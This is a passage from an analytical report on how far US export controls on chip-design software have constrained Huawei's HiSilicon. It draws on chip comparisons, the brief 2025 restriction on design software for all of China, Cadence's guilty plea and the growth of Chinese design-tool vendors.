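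Some experts doubt that LogicFolding is new. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights wrote in June that HiSilicon had "simply rebranded advanced packaging", an idea that cost and heat had held back for five decades. Nvidia and TSMC said much the same about 3D stacking, according to Caixin's *Huawei’s Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026), which adds that Intel's Lakefield, an earlier stacked processor, failed commercially. The teardown partly supports the sceptics, because AMD also puts cache on a separate bonded die. But Huawei's bonds are much denser, and it divided nearly every major block, not just one large cache.

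Hutcheson was most uncertain about how far Chinese EDA companies had come, and he thought they could turn out to be a major disruptive force. Andrew Kahng, an EDA researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told a Chinese newspaper that the industry could still gain the equivalent of two full process generations from better tools and methods, according to 虎嗅网's *华为发布"韬定律" 预计2031年实现等效1.4纳米芯片晶体管密度* (2026). If he is right, good tools could be worth more to HiSilicon than to a company that can buy a finer process. Kahng also expected Huawei's goal of a "1.4 nm equivalent" chip by 2031 to hold only on certain measures, and probably not on clock speed, yield or cost.

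The Chinese research firm ICwise, which gave the four-to-five-year estimate mentioned earlier, is less optimistic about the timing. According to Digital Today, ICwise said that researchers worldwide were still at an early stage and that four to five years was a minimum, so 3D tools fit for mass production would arrive in mid-2030 at the earliest. To release the stacked Ascend 990 around 2030 as planned, HiSilicon would have to finish the layout in about 2029, before ICwise expects the tools to be ready.

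## How binding have the design-software controls been?

A control on design software is binding if it changes which chips Huawei can design, when it can finish them or what they cost, beyond the effects of losing its foundries. Suppose HiSilicon could have designed a 3 nm processor with current Synopsys tools. Withholding the tools did not deprive Huawei of that processor, because no foundry able to make it could lawfully have delivered it. But if HiSilicon needed an extra year to lay out a chip because it lacked the tools, and SMIC was ready to make that chip, the control was binding for that year.

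Huawei lost both its software suppliers and its main foundry, so nobody can observe the effect of losing only one. The alternatives are to compare Huawei at different dates and to compare its chips with those of companies that kept their suppliers.

### The gap from 2020 to 2023

HiSilicon lost access to design-software updates in May 2019 and received its last deliveries from TSMC in September 2020. It released the Kirin 9000 seventeen months after losing the updates, but its next new flagship Kirin came out almost three years after the TSMC deliveries ended. At first sight, this suggests the software control wasn't binding, since HiSilicon released its best chip yet without updates and stopped releasing new flagships only when it lost TSMC.

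The effects of losing design software take time to appear because a foundry can keep making existing designs. Fuller (2021), in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, estimated that Huawei would not need newly designed replacements until about two years after the listing. On that estimate, any damage from the software control would have appeared from about May 2021, in the middle of the gap.

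The software loss may also have come later than May 2019. *Cutting Off Our Nose to Spite Our Face* (Fuller, 2020) cites an industry source who said that Huawei's contracts with the vendors ran for only one year and that Washington had rejected every application for an export licence. Other designers said that contract lengths in China varied. If the source was right, Huawei's last valid software licences expired by mid-May 2020, when the US announced the foundry rule. Huawei would then have lost access to design software and foundries at almost the same time.

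The end of the gap is more informative, because Washington is not known to have relaxed the software control for Huawei before August 2023. Something else probably ended the gap, and the visible change was at SMIC. In early 2021, SMIC's best process in mass production was 14 nm, and its output on that process had not yet reached 15,000 wafers a month, according to Fuller. TSMC offered 120,000 a month at 7 nm and 50,000 at 5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner's firm first reported 7 nm-class chips from SMIC in mid-2022, and the Kirin 9000S followed about a year later on an improved version of that process.

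That year is a rough upper limit on the delay caused by software alone. It assumes that SMIC could have made a flagship Kirin as soon as it shipped any 7 nm-class chip, which is optimistic because SMIC still had to develop N+2 and raise its output. The limit could still be too low if SMIC needed HiSilicon's test designs to develop the process, because slow design work would then have delayed SMIC as well. Huawei also had less reason to hurry at first because it had stockpiled TSMC's chips, and Fuller reported that some of the stocks might last until about March 2022.

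### Xiaomi's chip from TSMC

Xiaomi, another Chinese phone maker, kept access to TSMC's manufacturing and American design software, both of which HiSilicon lost. In May 2025 it launched the XRING O1, which TSMC made on its second-generation 3 nm process, N3E, according to TechInsights' *Xiaomi Xring 01 SoC Floorplan Analysis*. 3DTested, citing the Financial Times, reports that Xiaomi uses American design software.

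The table compares the XRING O1 with the Kirin 9030 Pro and with the Kirin 990 5G, which HiSilicon designed before the cut-off for TSMC to manufacture.

| Chip | Process | Fastest core | Top clock | American design software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 990 5G (2019) | TSMC, 7 nm with EUV | Arm Cortex-A76 | 2.86 GHz | Full support until May 2019 |
| Kirin 9030 Pro (2025) | SMIC N+3 | Huawei TaiShan | 2.75 GHz | No lawful supply or support |
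| Xiaomi XRING O1 (2025) | TSMC N3E | Arm Cortex-X925 | 3.9 GHz | Lawful supply |

The fastest core in Xiaomi's XRING O1 runs at a 42% higher clock speed than the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, based on figures in Gizmochina (2025). In the site's tests, the XRING O1 also beat Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite, then a current flagship, while the Kirin 9030 Pro performed like Android flagships from three years earlier.

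Both companies are Chinese and both chips are for expensive phones of the same year, so a general shortage of Chinese engineering talent can't explain the difference. Xiaomi also had much less experience than HiSilicon. TechInsights' *Xiaomi Xring O1 Forges a New Path in Flagship Silicon* recounts that the XRING O1 was Xiaomi's first in-house phone processor since the Surge S1, and that the company had worked on simpler chips in between.

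But the comparison can't separate the effect of design tools from that of factories, because Xiaomi had better access to both. Xiaomi also licensed its processor and graphics cores from Arm, while HiSilicon designed its own. Xiaomi's chip has no built-in modem and relies on a separate one from MediaTek, according to TechInsights' *Xiaomi Unveils XRING O1 in Flagship 15S Pro*. The 42% therefore reflects the combined differences in manufacturing process, core design and tools.

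Xiaomi's next chip comes closer to showing the effect of a software control alone. The XRING O3 of August 2026 uses N3P, an improved 3 nm process from TSMC, according to HotHardware. Xiaomi can buy ordinary American design software, but since October 2022 the vendors have needed a licence to send it software specially designed for gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC uses at 2 nm. In June 2025, Gizmochina argued that limits on design software could hold Xiaomi at 3 nm. The XRING O3's use of a 3 nm process is consistent with that argument, but Xiaomi may have found 2 nm too expensive.

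### Older chips on similar processes

Using the Kirin 990 5G for comparison removes most of the difference in manufacturing process. TSMC made that chip on N7+, its first process with EUV. Ahmad and Wagner note that Huawei was the only N7+ customer. At a similar density, HiSilicon reached 2.86 GHz with American support and 2.75 GHz without it, a difference of only 4%.

That small difference could still hide a larger effect of the tools. The TaiShan core does much more work per clock cycle than the Cortex-A76, and such cores are usually harder to run at high clock speeds. HiSilicon's engineers also had six more years of experience by then, which may have made up for worse software.

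Apple's M1, a laptop chip from 2020, allows a more useful calculation. TSMC made it on a 5 nm process, so Apple had the advantage in manufacturing. Ahmad and Wagner found that its fast core does 57% more integer work than the Kirin 9030 Pro's fastest core at about the same power, and 35% more per clock cycle. The difference in clock speed accounts for the rest:

1.57 / 1.35 ≈ 1.16

The larger part, work per cycle, depends mainly on how engineers organise the core and how many transistors they can use. HiSilicon was already behind in this before the restrictions. In 2019, Arm's server core was 52% faster than HiSilicon's on the same TSMC node. A poor timing tool or an inferior router would show most directly in the remaining 16%, but SMIC's slower process must account for much of that too.

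These figures make it unlikely that design software alone caused a large loss of speed, but they don't rule out a less direct effect. Faster simulators and emulators let engineers try more versions of a core before choosing one, so worse tools could also reduce how much work the core does per cycle.

### The suspension of 2025

For a few weeks in 2025, the US government restricted design software for all of China. Chinese companies such as Xiaomi could still use their foundries, so this looked like a chance to see the effect of a software control alone.

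Cadence and Siemens received letters from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dated 23 May, and Synopsys received one on 29 May. Cadence's letter required a licence for design software and technology in two export categories, 3D991 and 3E991, if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. BIS cited the risk of military use. It normally uses such "is informed" letters to require licences for particular customers or shipments. *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, called it new to treat China itself as the risk.

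Synopsys (2025) suspended its financial forecasts the same day. Schnitger Corporation's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025) reports that Synopsys had discussed them with investors the day before, and that Cadence left its own forecasts unchanged. Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025) reported that Synopsys' shares lost more than 10% in two days.

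In an internal letter, Synopsys told its staff in China that the rules "broadly prohibit the sales of our products and services in China". It stopped deliveries and new orders while awaiting clarification, according to the Taipei Times (2025). It also closed its support portal to Chinese customers, and the measures covered global companies' employees in China, Tech Monitor reported. By mid-June Synopsys had resumed selling some hardware and circuit blocks to existing customers, but not its main design tools, according to TrendForce.

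Installed software kept working in China, but updates and patches stopped. 3DTested expected the controls to affect Lenovo and Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining hardware, as well as Xiaomi. Stewart Randall wrote in TechNode that companies whose contracts were about to end could face design delays, while others had more time to find alternatives.

On 2 July the Bureau told the vendors that the restrictions no longer applied. The withdrawal came less than a month after Washington and Beijing agreed to ease their export curbs, including China's on critical minerals, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). Siemens had restored full access by the next day (Hemmelgarn, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025), and Synopsys (2025) said it was working to do the same. The withdrawal did not help Huawei,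 because the Entity List still barred the vendors from supplying it.

#### Why the interruption tests little

The restriction lasted 34 days for Synopsys and 40 days for Cadence and Siemens. If a typical licence runs for 2.7 years and expiry dates are evenly spread, the share of licences that would have expired in 40 days is

40 / (2.7 × 365) ≈ 4%

If vendors issue a new key every year, the share rises to about 11%. Foundries update their process design kits roughly once a month, so most designers missed one or two updates. A project that takes a year or more can usually tolerate that. Huawei had already been cut off for six years, so the suspension provides no evidence of how much it depended on US design software.

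The restriction did affect customers' trust. On Synopsys's September earnings call (Synopsys 2025), chief executive Sassine Ghazi said that customers were still affected after the restriction ended. Chinese companies were asking whether to make multi-year commitments, and whether they would be able to finish a chip design and send it for manufacturing if they started one. Ghazi gave this as one reason sales of circuit blocks fell 8% to $428 million that quarter. A Morgan Stanley analyst on the call put the shortfall against expectations at roughly $120 million.

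Besides China, Ghazi blamed problems at a large foundry customer and Synopsys' own decisions about which products to develop. Reuters reported that Synopsys' shares fell by nearly 18.5% after the announcement, but total revenue was still 14% higher than a year before, according to Synopsys (2025). A year later, the circuit-block business was growing again, according to Synopsys (2026).

Xiaomi apparently suffered no long delay. It launched the XRING O3 fifteen months after the O1, again with TSMC as its manufacturer, according to AsiaOne's *Xiaomi launches new Xring chip, partners with TSMC for production, sources say* (2026).

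### Is the control weak because installed software can't be recalled?

Richardson and Aarne think the controls are more likely to inconvenience Chinese designers who use American software than to stop them. A vendor can't take back software it has already delivered. Richardson and Aarne argue that analysts who called earlier software controls effective had probably confused them with hardware controls. The 2019 listing, for example, also restricted Huawei's access to processors from Intel and AMD.

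ZTE, which had little chip-design ability of its own and depended heavily on American chips, nearly collapsed when Washington cut it off in 2018. According to Fuller, some American officials wrongly assumed that adding Huawei to the Entity List would hit it equally hard. Huawei could design many of its own chips and still had TSMC to make them, so Washington then restricted the foundries.

#### Cadence's guilty plea

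The best evidence on enforcement comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls by supplying the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. Cadence's export control officer told employees about the university's listing the day it happened, in February 2015, but Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary still exported design tools to the university at least 59 times.

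The warning evidently reached the people involved. In March 2016, an employee of the subsidiary gave colleagues a presentation on the embargo and the suspected use of the university's supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions. Sales staff earned commissions for meeting quotas. Some employees hid the real customer's identity from others at Cadence, including compliance staff.

Cadence stopped these sales itself, almost five years before the penalties. It will pay more than $140 million in total, after the two agencies credit part of each other's fines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) values the exports at $45.3 million. If nearly all of that had been profit, a company that cared only about money would have needed to expect at least a

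45.3 / 140 ≈ 32%

chance of such a penalty to be deterred. The figure is crude, since hardware costs money to make and a guilty plea also damages a company's reputation. But it suggests that penalties on this scale deter little unless the authorities discover a large share of violations.

One case can't show how common such sales are, and this one ended in 2021. Cadence has since strengthened its controls. HiSilicon is a much better-known customer than the "Central South CAD Center", although a shell company could hide HiSilicon's name in the same way. A foreign vendor's representative told Fuller in July 2020 that at least one listed company had already set up a front to obtain licences.

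Fuller also saw a commercial reason for vendors not to pursue Huawei for using their software without paying. The vendors would lose some revenue, but if Huawei had to finance alternatives, they might one day face a new competitor. The incentive is plausible, but no evidence shows that the vendors acted on it.

The main evidence that the control is weak is that chips keep coming out. Randall writes in TechNode that Chinese companies spend enormous resources on workarounds. HiSilicon may need more engineers for each layout, wider safety margins or more test chips than a company with current tools. By the definition used here, such burdens would make the control binding even if no product is late, but Huawei doesn't publish data on them.

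### Does it bind slowly, as the tools age?

Randall expects workarounds to keep Chinese companies in business but writes that they "will never be leading edge, or lowest cost". In July 2025 Randall also said that Kirin and Ascend chips still relied on imported design software. That conflicts with Ahmad and Wagner's view that Huawei already had domestic tools. Neither source has direct evidence. If Randall is right and HiSilicon has no hidden supplier, its newest American software was at least four years old by that July, so any effects of its age should have begun to show.

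One place to look is the size of the circuits. Between N+2 and N+3, SMIC reduced both the gate pitch and the height of a standard cell by about 9.5%, so the same cell takes up

0.905² ≈ 0.82

of its old area, a reduction of 18%. If HiSilicon's layout software had struggled with the new process, detours in the wiring and extra safety margins would have used up part of that saving, and whole blocks would have shrunk by less than 18%. They shrank by more. The medium processor cores became about 22% smaller and the largest core, without its private cache, 21% smaller. Each graphics unit shrank by about 28%, even though HiSilicon added ray tracing.

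SMIC's narrower breaks between cells probably explain some of the extra reduction, and HiSilicon also changed its layouts. Either way, the 2025 chip shows no sign that layout quality was falling behind the process. The areas don't indicate how many engineers or months the work took.

The tools may be going out of date slowly because SMIC's process changes slowly. Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible next step, "N+4", with a gate pitch of 54 nm instead of 57 and cells 198 nm high instead of 228. HiSilicon would need new libraries and rules for it, but the basic transistor would be familiar. In the step they project after that, power wiring moves to the back of the wafer, which routing software from 2019 can't lay out. Both steps are projections by outside analysts, but if SMIC follows them, the old tools could become inadequate quite suddenly.

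### Does it bind only together with the factory controls?

Richardson and Aarne note that, when they wrote, the US government had never restricted design software without also restricting hardware. The 2025 suspension has since come closest to a software-only control, but it was too short to show what a lasting one would do.

If Washington let TSMC supply Huawei again but kept the software control, HiSilicon could probably return to 5 nm, which it had already used for the Kirin 9000. At 3 nm, it would need tools that TSMC supports for that process, and it could not lawfully get them from the American vendors. At 2 nm, its old tools would also lack features for the new transistor. The software control would then be seriously binding.

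If Washington let the vendors supply HiSilicon but kept the factory controls, HiSilicon's engineers would get bug fixes, better optimisation and new emulators. They could probably finish designs sooner and make them somewhat smaller or faster, but SMIC would still have to manufacture them on N+3. HiSilicon would gain much less from this than from access to a modern factory.

The factory controls seem to mask the effect of the software control more than they strengthen it, because they keep HiSilicon on manufacturing processes its old tools can handle. The software control would matter most if the factory controls stopped limiting HiSilicon, either because Washington relaxed them or because SMIC made a large advance.

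Stacked chips are an important exception, because design software can limit Huawei even at the factories it has. But it is unclear how much the controls contribute to that limit, since the American vendors may not sell a suitable tool either.

### Has it created a domestic competitor?

A report on The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that export controls speed up the "design-out" of American technology, where customers replace it in their products and tools. By its figures, the American share of semiconductor design revenue fell from over 50% in 2015 to 46% in 2020, but this is poor evidence for the argument because most of that period came before the controls on Huawei.

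The timing of Chinese investment is better evidence. According to Fuller, Beijing put more money into design software only after Washington listed Huawei. The American tariffs and the ZTE crisis of 2018 had not led it to renew its push for independence in chips. The first round of the country's main chip fund invested only about 25 million yuan in Empyrean, according to Fuller's earlier paper. The second round, launched in July 2019, invested 20 times as much, or around 500 million yuan, in a design-software company called Giga-da.

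Design software needs more than funding to improve. Randall writes in TechNode that it gets better mainly when customers use it on real projects and run into its bugs. Before 2019, HiSilicon had little reason to spend its engineers' time on inferior Chinese tools. The controls gave Chinese vendors a demanding customer that could not easily return to Synopsys, and Phlexing's joint work with Huawei is one result.

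Other Chinese companies had less reason to support substitutes while they could still buy American tools. Fuller predicted that a wider control would lead more of them to do so. Such a control was briefly in place during the 2025 suspension, when an Empyrean marketing director said the company aimed to become a top-tier vendor.

Serving Huawei is very different from threatening Synopsys, though. Kleinhans (2022) agreed that controls encourage China to develop its own tools, but thought Chinese competitors for the most advanced designs were highly unlikely to emerge this decade. The three big vendors still had about 80% of the Chinese market in 2025. Synopsys' quarterly revenue rose by 42% in the year to July 2026, partly because it had bought Ansys, a maker of simulation software. If the controls are creating a global competitor, it has not yet visibly hurt Synopsys' overall sales.

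### Fuller's forecast after five years

In November 2020 Fuller predicted that Chinese efforts to replace American design tools and factory equipment were "very unlikely to succeed" over the next five years. For design tools, one reason was that Chinese vendors were small. They sold only $77 million of software in 2019, about 10% of their home market, and employed about 300 development engineers, against more than 5,000 at Synopsys. Another reason was that the American vendors worked with leading foundries while a new process was still in development, but Chinese vendors got access only afterwards.

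The forecast held for design tools. In mid-2025, shortly before the five years ended, Randall found that the Chinese tools that had passed customer trials were mainly for analogue circuits or older processes. In November 2026, a year after the deadline, Phlexing's chairman announced the first complete Chinese tool chain to be tried on a real chip project. Huawei's 2023 claim about 14 nm design tools counts against the forecast only if replacing tools for older processes is enough to "succeed".

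The forecast would be riskier for the next five years, because Chinese vendors no longer have the same disadvantage in access. The American vendors can't freely support SMIC's most advanced processes, while Phlexing is developing process design kits with Huawei. Chinese vendors may now be the ones with early access to these processes.

Losing access to foundries hurt Huawei more than losing American design software, the opposite of what Fuller predicted in a 2020 paper. Fuller expected design to be the harder problem because no country offered a lawful substitute for the American tools, while foundries might replace American machines fairly quickly if they chose to. No foundry is known to have built an advanced production line free of American technology for Huawei. HiSilicon kept designing chips, but had to wait until SMIC could make its flagship phone processors.

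In the 2021 article, Fuller went further and wrote that without American tools it would be "basically impossible for Huawei to design chips". The chips HiSilicon has released since don't disprove this, because it probably still had some of those tools. In the same article, Fuller called continued access to American software, preferably through shell companies, Huawei's most promising option.
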